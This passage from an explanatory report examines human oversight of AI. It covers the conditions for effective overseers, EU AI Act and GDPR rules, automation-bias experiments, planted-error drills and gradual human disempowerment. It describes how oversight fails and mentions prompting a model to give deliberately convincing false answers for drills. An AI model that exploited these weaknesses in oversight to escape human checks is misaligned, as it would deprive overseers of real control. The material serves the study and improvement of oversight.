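- Causal power: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
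- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it.
- Self-control: the overseer can choose any available course of action and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risks, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

Someone too tired to concentrate lacks self-control in this sense, as does someone whose job is too dull for anyone to stay focused on. A racist admissions officer might meet every condition except fitting intentions, and use the power to override the system to do harm.

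On this account, a person is morally responsible for how they deal with a risk if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. Competence is not a separate condition, but people without it rarely know enough to step in, so a loss of skill weakens oversight mainly by reducing epistemic access. For example, someone who can no longer read code may not know when to press a stop button, even though they are still able to press it.

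### Three overseers who fall short

In each case below, a person has the formal right to reject an AI system's output but almost never does. The reasons and remedies differ from case to case.

| | Reviewer with no time | Expert who sees only the AI's summary | Junior who may object but never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Usually | Yes | Only if objections change anything |
| Epistemic access | No | Knows the field but not the case | Perhaps |
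| Self-control | Yes, until tired | Yes | Perhaps |
| Fitting intentions | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, if avoiding trouble comes first |

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on borderline cases or on the kinds of answers that the AI was likely to overmark. The workshops were small and explored how participants experienced the task, so they don't show which approach catches the most wrong marks.

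Such a reviewer can change any mark and wants the marks to be right, but cannot tell which ones are wrong, so asking for more care would not help. If the reviewer has only a split second to override an output, they lose causal power as well.

An asylum specialist who receives only an AI summary lacks epistemic access, even if she has 20 years' experience and plenty of time, because she doesn't know what the claimant said. More time would help only if she could use it to read the transcript. If she has the transcript but doesn't read it, the problem is instead that she doesn't care enough or that her employer has given her too many cases.

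The junior is the hardest to judge. Every output so far may have been correct, leaving nothing to object to. The junior's manager may ignore objections, which would make the right to object what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", like a stop button that isn't connected to anything. Or objecting may work but be unpleasant. Sterz and colleagues count an unattractive option as a real one, so in that case the junior would have causal power, but might care more about avoiding trouble than about stopping errors. They note that making people accountable can have this effect. Staff who must file a report whenever they override the system may let an output stand if they cannot easily argue against it.

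A record of zero objections fits all of these explanations. To tell them apart, an employer would have to check what happened the last time somebody objected and whether the junior recognises an output known to be wrong.

One weakness of the definition is that an employer can test whether an override button works, but can hardly tell whether an overseer knows enough without seeing how many errors they catch. Sterz and colleagues accept that words such as "sufficient" are vague, because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. They do not say how much is enough in a given case.

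### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include products or parts of products that affect safety, covered by Annex I, and systems used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and asylum. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites an official estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The Act does not bind the UK Home Office, but it could apply to an immigration office in an EU country that uses a similar tool.

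Under Article 14, the provider, meaning the company that develops a system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which has the text as amended to July 2026, lists what the system must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
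- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or to disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt.

Sterz and colleagues match this list to their conditions. Being able to reverse an output or halt the system requires causal power and self-control, while understanding and interpretation belong to epistemic access. Fitting intentions have almost no counterpart in the list, because the Act regulates conduct rather than motives. Sterz and colleagues also note that the list covers a system's output but not its input. This matters for the asylum specialist, who could interpret a summary correctly and still not know about a passage it left out. A court might decide that monitoring for faults includes comparing the summary with the transcript, but the article does not state this explicitly.

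Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate.

#### Awareness of automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one the Act mentions. The European Parliament had earlier warned that people might trust AI more than their own judgment and miss chances to refine their skills, but the final recitals (the introductory paragraphs that set out a law's reasons) don't include this warning.

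The wording requires only that overseers can remain *aware* of the bias. A provider might conclude that a warning in the manual is enough, but a warning would probably achieve little, since even 20 hours of training did not make the doctors in Pakistan immune. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, providers should have to find out whether their measures work.

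Even a conscientious provider controls only part of the problem. It designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, sets the workload. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that deployers must address the causes of that bias they control.

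Article 14 could also lead overseers to rely on AI too little. It warns against relying on AI too much but not too little, so a provider might encourage overseers to overrule the system, just to be safe. Overseers would then reject some good outputs, which would harm both the deployer and the people whose cases were decided wrongly.

Breaches would be hard to prove. One bad decision rarely shows bias, because a person can agree with a wrong output for many reasons. Experts could instead look at records, such as time stamps showing that a reviewer spent four seconds on each case. But they may disagree about what the right decision was.

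Laux and Ruschemeier illustrate this with a hiring tool whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool has missed the 80% target. A reviewer who accepts the list may have trusted the tool too much, or may have sensibly judged that a difference of one person proves nothing. EU discrimination law sets no fixed percentage that would settle the matter.

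#### When the duties apply

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Days before, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were not ready.

| High-risk system | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components under Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
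| Already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Already on the market, but intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

An immigration office that introduced a high-risk tool in November 2027 could therefore use it until August 2030 without Article 14 applying, as long as nobody significantly changed its design. The same regulation also softened the duty of providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understand AI, so they now have to take measures that support this understanding.

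The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk, and leave guidance on the duties for later. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft makes clear that involving a person does not stop a system from being high-risk. But the Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for an assessment, if they pose no significant risk and do not profile people. The provider of a summarising tool might claim this exemption, although a summary can influence a decision precisely because it comes first.

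### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already protects people from decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

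The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the law by having an employee sign whatever the computer produces. A German loan dispute tested the related question of who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a lender had turned down a woman, OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the decisions. The court in Wiesbaden that referred the case was concerned that, if the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score's logic, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know it.

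The CJEU closed the gap by moving the decision back a step. In the wording quoted by the law firm Michalsons, a credit agency that produces a score is itself making an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract. The court relied on a finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases, as Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports. The lender's staff could still be involved without changing the result. The CJEU also treated Article 22 as a general prohibition, so people do not have to invoke it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

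The judgment comes close to recognising real authority in law, but a refusal rate is a crude measure of that authority. A bank that independently examined every applicant's accounts might refuse nearly as many people with low scores as a bank that looked only at the score.

#### What it implies for shortlists and summaries

When an AI tool picks 10 of 200 job applicants, Article 22 matters most for the 190 the tool leaves out. If the manager never sees their applications, no person has decided to reject them. The GDPR's recitals give online recruiting without human intervention as an example of automated decision-making. The employer could hardly defend the rejections by showing that the manager interviewed the other ten carefully. After the SCHUFA ruling, a separate company that supplies the ranking may also be making a decision if employers draw strongly on that ranking.

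A summary is harder to fit into this scheme than a credit score, which predicts whether someone will repay. A low score points towards refusal, but a plain summary of an asylum interview points to no particular outcome, so nobody can count how often officials follow it. A claimant would have to argue that leaving out a passage was in effect a decision. That argument would be much stronger if the tool also recommended an outcome and officials almost always adopted it.

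The CJEU sent OQ's case back to the Wiesbaden court to examine whether German law authorised the scoring. In a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The CJEU held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests. Neither judgment concerned a language model's summary, so it remains uncertain how far the reasoning extends to one.

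### Whether oversight rules do harm

Some critics think such rules can make things worse. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world. He argued that they assume people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, although people in experiments often fail to do so. In his view, the policies provide a good deal of reassurance without much protection, so agencies can adopt flawed systems more easily and blame front-line staff when something goes wrong.

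A benefits office might want to use a tool known to reject one in five eligible claimants. Using the tool on its own would be indefensible. The plan sounds reasonable if the office promises that a caseworker will review every rejection, even though nobody has measured how many wrongful rejections caseworkers catch. If they catch a quarter, 15% of eligible claimants are still denied benefits.

Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. At present, critics usually have to show that oversight has failed, often after the system has been in use for years.

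Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed and that it would be a mistake to give up on human oversight before establishing what makes it effective. One study they cite, by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), looked at staff who screened calls to an American child-protection hotline. When a technical fault made their risk-scoring tool show wrong scores, the screeners were less likely to follow it, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They also had information about each case from other sources, unlike the specialist who sees only a summary.

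This reply weakens the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but not the demand for evidence that oversight works. If oversight works in one office and fails in another, an agency has more reason to test its own arrangements. Laux and Ruschemeier read Article 14 as requiring providers to check that their measures work, a requirement that would put part of Green's proposal into practice.

A stronger objection is that Green's test could delay useful tools. Officials working without AI have seldom had to prove their accuracy, and if a tool would halve their errors, each month of waiting for approval does harm. Green's approach can accommodate this if agencies compare the proposed arrangement with current practice instead of with perfection. A single approval before launch would not be enough, however, because a trial with one version of a language model may reveal little about how well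 staff would catch the next version's mistakes.

### Who takes the blame

Green's point about front-line staff echoes the "moral crumple zone", a concept the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to a failed automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many people blame on operator error. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, but the control room indicator showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators took this to mean that it had closed.

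Sterz and colleagues argue that people who lack causal power or epistemic access are not morally responsible, so the person blamed in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone does not deserve it. By the same test, an official who has the transcript and an hour to read it is responsible for not opening it. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal responsibility can follow different rules.

Overseers seem to sense when they lack control. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and its crash, than people who had a choice. This does not protect them from other people's blame, and it may make them try less hard if they come to believe that nothing they do matters.

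### The person the decision is about

All of these conditions concern the overseer. Ji objects that research on human oversight concentrates on the judge, doctor or caseworker who uses an AI system, and neglects the person whose life the decision affects. That person also needs the chance to understand the decision, question it and help reshape it. Ji writes mainly about life-changing choices, such as a career or a course of study, but the point also applies to official decisions.

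A claimant knows what they said in an asylum interview and may notice if a summary leaves something out, while even an expert official who has only the summary cannot. If the office sent claimants the summary before deciding, they could check it using knowledge its staff lack. The rights in Article 22 to put one's side and contest a decision serve a similar purpose, but they cover only some automated decisions, and an organisation may wait until after the decision to honour them.

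Ji also thinks a right to challenge an outcome can come too late in another sense. Researchers have proposed telling rejected applicants what they would need to change to succeed, such as earning more or paying off a debt. That advice assumes the system's criteria for a good applicant are right. Ji wants institutions to keep lasting records of the assumptions behind a recommendation, let people revisit earlier decisions, and offer second chances when a path the system recommended turns out badly.

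Contesting a decision takes time, confidence and often a lawyer. Ji warns that people with few resources are least able to absorb a system's mistakes, and they may also be least able to point them out. A claimant who cannot read the language of the summary will not notice what is missing from it. If an office reads the transcript only when someone complains, it will correct errors only for people who know how to complain.

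## Measures meant to keep human judgment independent

The AI Act requires providers to make effective oversight possible but leaves the method to them. The simplest measure is to warn people that an assistant may be biased, but warnings did not reduce the effect of the bias in the autocomplete experiments. Researchers have tested or proposed several other measures, each aimed at a particular failure.

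| Failure | Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer shapes a person's view before they have one | Judging first, then seeing the answer | Mixed, mostly from simulated AI |
| People accept answers without examining them | Signals or questions at the moment of decision | One positive trial of a signal; unclear results for questions |
| Checking takes too much work | Explanations and sources | Many tests; they help if they make checking easier |
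| People consider only one option | Evidence for and against several options | Mainly a proposal |
| Nobody knows how many errors reviewers miss | Planted errors | Common in experiments; a proposal for workplaces |
| Reviewers repeat the AI's mistakes | A second reviewer who has not seen its answer | A proposal, with indirect support |
| Skill and attention fade | Regular work without AI, rotation, breaks | Proposals |

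### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People who see an AI assistant's answer before forming their own can anchor on it. Designers can prevent this with a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think before they can accept an answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where checklists and diagnostic pauses serve the same purpose.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs in an online experiment with 199 people. For each pictured meal, participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace and was right 75% of the time. In one design, people chose first and could revise their choice after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they had to click to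 see it.

In cases where the AI was wrong, people working without it found the right ingredient 49% of the time. They found it only 8% of the time when they immediately saw the AI's suggestion and explanation, and 27% of the time with the forcing designs. Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's mistakes. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment does not show that judging first works best.

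Across all the meals, accuracy was about the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since forcing helped people when the AI was wrong, it probably made them slightly less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. At these rates, forcing would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 79% of the time. If the AI were right 95% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by nearly 4 points. This calculation is rough because it rests on small differences between rounded averages, but it shows how a measure that helps with a poor assistant could do harm with a good one.

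#### The heart-sound trial

Doctors are often told to interpret a test themselves before they look at an AI's reading. The editorial *Artificial intelligence in human physiology* gives this advice for tests that include recorded heart sounds. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested it with 48 participants. They describe the participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students.

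Each participant classified 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half, chosen at random, saw the AI's recommendation before listening. The other half listened, gave an answer, and could change it after seeing the recommendation. The researchers told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but they had edited its recommendations so that accuracy fell over four blocks of ten sounds, from 90% to 60%, 50%, and then zero. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

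The doctors' final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, those who had judged first scored 52% and the others 65%. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so every mistake in that block matched the AI's answer. The doctors would have made some of these mistakes on their own. But among those who judged first, initial answers stayed about as accurate throughout, and final answers were worse because doctors abandoned correct initial ones.

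Schlicker and colleagues suggest that doctors who disagreed with a supposedly excellent system doubted themselves instead of the system. The doctors' confidence in their first answers fell over the study's blocks, although the answers got no worse. Their average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Many of the data analysts in Anthropic's trial also gave up their own view when the agent disagreed.

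Only six of the 48 participants, three in each group, mentioned the decline unprompted afterwards. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said it had become less reliable.

The 13-point gap in the last block is imprecise. The spread of the scores implies a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it, and over all four blocks the two groups did about equally well. The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt that judging first protects people, but only weak evidence that it harms them. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results, and the mismatched pictures may partly explain the result in the last block. Real faults may also be subtler than a fall from 90% to zero within 40 cases. The researchers finished collecting data in May 2024. They did not use a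 language model, so they could not test how doctors respond to an assistant that gives fluent reasons.

Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers are better placed than individual doctors to detect such faults. If an AI that usually calls 20% of heart sounds abnormal suddenly calls 45% abnormal, the change would be obvious in a hospital's records, but a doctor who sees six patients in a morning could easily miss it.

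*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs were especially ineffective for people who do not enjoy demanding thought. Buçinca and colleagues also found that such people benefited less from forcing designs.

A chatbot could ask for the user's view before giving advice, but an assistant that knows what the user thinks may simply agree. Mitchell and colleagues propose having users of AI agents record their own decision first, which would also leave a record that an organisation could examine later. If the assistant could not read that record, it could not adjust its advice to match the user's view, and the organisation could count how often people changed their minds and check whether they were right to.

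### Signals and questions that prompt scrutiny

Judging every case twice takes effort even in the many cases where the AI is right. A signal marking doubtful cases could direct that effort better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested such a signal on 72 doctors with training in AI. The doctors assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors the researchers had inserted. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a percentage and a traffic light showing three AI models' confidence in the recommendation.

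According to the registration of *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the light is red if the models' average confidence is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if the average is higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85% and the three models rate a recommendation at 95%, 90% and 40%, the average is 75%, so the doctor sees a red light.

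Doctors with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence for any of these measures with a fairly recent language model. Flawed advice lowered scores by 14 points in the same team's earlier trial, so the signals may offset much of the harm, though the two trials used different doctors and models.

The score covers all six cases, so some of the gain may come from doctors making better use of good advice. The doctors also always got both signals together, so either one alone might have produced the effect. The traffic light may work less well on real errors than on planted ones. GPT-5.1, which wrote the advice, was also one of the three models that rated it, and it could presumably detect a mistake that researchers had planted more easily than one of its own. The other two models may miss the same mistakes,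 since different models tend to get the same items wrong. If all three miss a mistake, a green light could leave a doctor less careful than no light would.

Questions can also interrupt automatic acceptance of AI output. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five writing tasks, three of which had planted errors. Before reviewing a draft, some people answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some answered questions about what would happen if a step changed, some answered both kinds, and some answered neither.

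People who were asked about assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than people who were asked about changes, but neither group differed significantly from people who were asked no questions. An analysis that adjusted for participants' traits linked the questions about assumptions to less accurate reviews. Participants found the questions about changes more helpful, although the group that answered them accepted flawed drafts most often.

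### Explanations and competing options

Explanations often make an AI system's answer more convincing whether or not it is right, even though seeing the reasoning might help someone spot a flaw in it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, which tested AI systems about as accurate as the participants. Explanations led people to accept more recommendations, both right and wrong, and did not improve the combined decisions.

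*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people less likely to answer correctly when a language model was wrong. People answered correctly 21.8% of the time when they saw only the model's answer and 17.2% when they also saw an explanation. Showing sources without an explanation raised the figure to 31.8%, but adding an explanation to the sources lowered it to 23.1%, removing most of their benefit.

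Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations help when they make checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task. They ran five experiments with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route ran through a wall.

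In small and medium mazes, people accepted wrong suggestions about as often with the highlighting as without it. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, highlighting reduced overreliance. Solving a maze that size takes a long time, but people could quickly check a suggestion by following the coloured line to see whether it crossed a wall. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when the explanations were easier to follow, and when a correct answer earned them more money. In the formula for when checking is worthwhile, an explanation that is easier to follow lowers *c*, the effort of a check.

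These explanations always exposed the AI's mistake, but a language model's explanations may not. Suppose an assistant tells a shopkeeper that she can deduct a new van from her taxes. Checking three fluent paragraphs of reasoning could take her as long as looking up the rule. She could check a link to the exact paragraph of the tax guide in a minute, but it would not show her an exception on another page.

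*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that explanations and forcing designs still centre on the machine's recommendation. It proposes systems that help people weigh several options instead. A doctor who suspects pneumonia could ask which findings support that diagnosis and which count against it, then ask the same about heart failure. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, candidate answers did not protect people from the model's mistakes. This result is discouraging, but it does not test the proposal, because the model chose the candidates and did not set out the evidence against each one.

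### Planted errors

An organisation could plant known errors and count how many its reviewers catch. This would show how many they miss, which none of these designs measures. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) compares this to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. The investigators choose an error that matters but is not too obvious, assess the risks and run the drill. Afterwards they check that it has caused no harm, and give feedback to anyone who missed the error.

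In one example from Hunter and colleagues, an AI assistant drafts doctors' replies to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a deliberate medical error as a drill. The email system stops the doctor from sending that draft. Doctors can suspend the drills if a reply is urgent. In settings such as nuclear command, where misleading the user could be catastrophic, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in training.

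Planted errors have worked as a way to measure oversight with recent AI agents, for example in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands and in *Looks Fine to Me*. It is less clear whether such drills make reviewers more careful. Hunter and colleagues propose a trial with about 150 medical students to find out. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining, but this is also untested.

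#### A worked example

Suppose an office plants 50 errors in AI summaries over three months and its reviewers catch 30. The estimated detection rate is 30/50, or 60%. Its standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.07,

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%. To halve the width of that interval, the office would have to plant 200 errors. If reviewers caught 35 of the next 50 after a training course, the improvement could easily be due to chance.

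The rate can also be used to estimate how many real errors reviewers missed. If they found 90 real errors in the same three months and caught real ones as often as planted ones, the summaries contained about 90/0.6 = 150, of which they missed 60. Given the confidence interval for the rate, the number missed could be between about 30 and 105.

These results are weak evidence about any one reviewer. If ten reviewers each received five planted errors, a reviewer with the average detection rate would catch two or fewer about a third of the time by chance. The office could use the audit to judge its procedures, but disciplining a reviewer on that basis would be unfair. If a few reviewers account for most of the misses, the formula also understates the uncertainty in the overall estimate.

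Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. People can only plant mistakes they have thought of. A false date added to a finished summary may also clash with the next sentence, whereas a model's own mistake tends to fit the surrounding text. Reviewers who know about the drills may look harder than usual. If reviewers caught only 30% of real errors, the 90 they found would imply 300 in total, with 210 missed.

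Planted errors can also be harder to catch than ordinary mistakes. Hunter and colleagues show how to instruct a model to give a false answer and make it as convincing as possible, and ordinary mistakes may be less convincing. How hard planted errors are to catch depends largely on which ones the office chooses, since some defects in *Looks Fine to Me* were far easier to catch than others.

Auditing real outputs avoids this problem. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Price for experts to spot-check medical AI or audit random samples of its work. But if 2% of outputs are wrong, experts would have to examine about 2,500 to find 50 errors. An office could use a smaller audit to learn what mistakes its assistant makes, and then plant similar ones.

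### Second reviewers, practice and rotation

A second reviewer might catch errors that the first misses. If each catches 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%, but the second adds nothing if both miss the same difficult errors. A second reviewer who has not seen the AI's answer is less likely to be misled by it. Shi and colleagues found that people working without AI shared fewer mistakes with the models than people who had AI help.

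Mitchell and colleagues recommend a second human check for actions with serious consequences. But a reviewer who has not seen the AI's answer must redo the work, and someone must settle disagreements. For an asylum claim, the reviewer would have to read the whole transcript, so an office could probably do this only for a sample or for the claims it is about to refuse. Each reviewer may also take less care knowing there is another.

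To preserve skills, Mitchell and colleagues want overseers to regularly do the underlying task without AI. An asylum official could, for example, read one transcript in ten without an AI summary. Based on the times measured in the Home Office's trial, this would add about two minutes per transcript, averaged over all transcripts. The official could then compare their notes with the AI's summary and see what the AI tends to leave out.

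Nobody knows whether one in ten would be enough. The Polish doctors in the colonoscopy study worked without AI on some days and still seemed to lose skill, though the clinics did not design those days as practice.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose breaks, shifts, and rotation between tasks or between assisted and unassisted work. These measures address tiredness and routine, but Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session, so fresh reviewers alone would not solve the problem. Rotation also leaves reviewers less informed, since someone who takes over an agent's work halfway through does not know what it has already done.

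Some proposals concern overseers' motives. Mitchell and colleagues think overseers should not benefit from approving an output or have targets that reward speed over scrutiny. In the grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants wanted a clear account of their responsibilities, a chance to contribute something meaningful, and contact with other overseers. The workshops did not test whether meeting these wishes helps people catch more errors.

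### Costs and workarounds

A 30-second wait before each answer adds 100 minutes to the workday of someone who handles 200 items a day. People also tend to dislike protective measures. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants who liked and trusted a design more did worse with it when the AI was wrong. A company that chose a design by user satisfaction could therefore end up with the least safe one.

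Users may also switch off a measure, as many do with Claude Code's permission prompts. Hunter and colleagues warn that staff who resent drills might turn to AI tools their employer does not monitor. Others might become anxious, or so suspicious that they reject good advice.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that employers could track how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the AI. But they warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that the figures may stop being informative once people have a reason to manipulate them. For example, a reviewer expected to spend five minutes on each file could leave it open while doing something else.

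The hardest drawback to see is that people lose some of the AI's benefit when it is right. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, the AI was right 90% of the time, but doctors using it were right only 81% of the time. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for oversight: people with AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. The doctors missed the first standard while the AI was working well, and the second once the AI began to fail.

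## Whether many small acts of reliance add up to a loss of human control

Planted errors and second reviewers can help one office keep control of its own decisions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society if companies, governments and households all hand over judgment to AI at the same time. This could happen even if no AI system seizes power and each system does what its users ask. The part of their argument about judgment and decisions has four premises.

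1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and judgment.
2. AI systems take over this work and judgment step by step.
3. Competition punishes those who hold back.
4. Influence, once lost, is hard to regain.

If many small acts of reliance add up to a loss of human control, people might still vote, hold office and sign decisions, but have little effect on what happens. In the extreme case, they could be unable to get what they need to live. Reliance could make oversight ineffective in a single hospital, but a society-wide loss of control requires the effect to spread and last. Kulveit and colleagues argue for this wider loss in a position paper presented at a machine-learning conference, using reasoning and historical examples instead of experiments.

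### Whether institutions need human judgment

People influence institutions deliberately, by voting or boycotting, but also by working in them. An official can apply a harsh rule leniently, and a soldier can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to underrate because nobody has seen a society without it. They point to states funded by oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

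Suppose an asylum office employs 500 officials and a minister proposes a rule that most of them find cruel. They can object, resign or interpret the rule generously, so the minister has to consider their views. If AI systems prepare the cases and 50 officials approve them, the minister needs only 50 people to cooperate.

But human discretion can also do harm, as the prejudice in the Dutch experiment on teachers' contracts showed. Kulveit and colleagues accept that institutions run by people have committed terrible crimes, and that an administration run largely by AI might be less corrupt and more efficient. Laws and elections also protect people whose work no institution needs, such as pensioners. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. That is possible, but they don't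 estimate how much of people's protection now comes from their work and how much from their votes and legal rights.

### Whether better advice strengthens control

People delegated consequential tasks in more than half of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026).

Delegating a task can increase a person's control over the result. A minister with time to read only 50 of 6,000 consultation replies learns more if an assistant sorts them all well. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the manager got much more of what she wanted with an adviser, even though the adviser effectively decided most cases. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose better forecasting tools and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They list how helping people differs from displacing their influence as a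 research question.

The model also shows how a manager could lose control with little sign of it. The overloaded manager is informed in 5% of cases and her adviser in 90%. If they want the same project 90% of the time, she can expect about 82% of the value of her best project. If that agreement slowly falls to 50%, her expected value drops to 48%, but the share of cases in which she overrules the adviser rises only from 0.5% to about 2%. She would need to keep careful records to notice the change.

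*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which humans gradually lose control, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while people were still better than AI at some parts of a decision, organisations would have a reason to leave those parts to people.

### Whether competition punishes caution

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and countries that keep strict human oversight to lose out to those that give AI systems more control. Rules that require oversight would help only for a time, because the more such rules cost, the more companies gain by evading them.

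*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes twenty professionals who used the same AI agent to complete a data-science test that a large US company uses in hiring. Those who delegated more to the agent finished more of the test, but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often left some of the test unfinished so they could break the problem down and check the agent's work. An employer who counted finished tasks without checking the answers would prefer the less careful candidates.

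Whether bad work loses customers and attracts regulators depends on who bears the losses, as the earlier example of a $20 check shows. A firm that pays for only the first $1,000 of each error gains $10 per output by not checking. If the law made it pay for the rare $500,000 errors as well, not checking would cost it about $40 per output, and firms that check would have the advantage. Premise 3 therefore holds for oversight that mainly benefits outsiders, or whose benefits nobody can see, but not for oversight in general.

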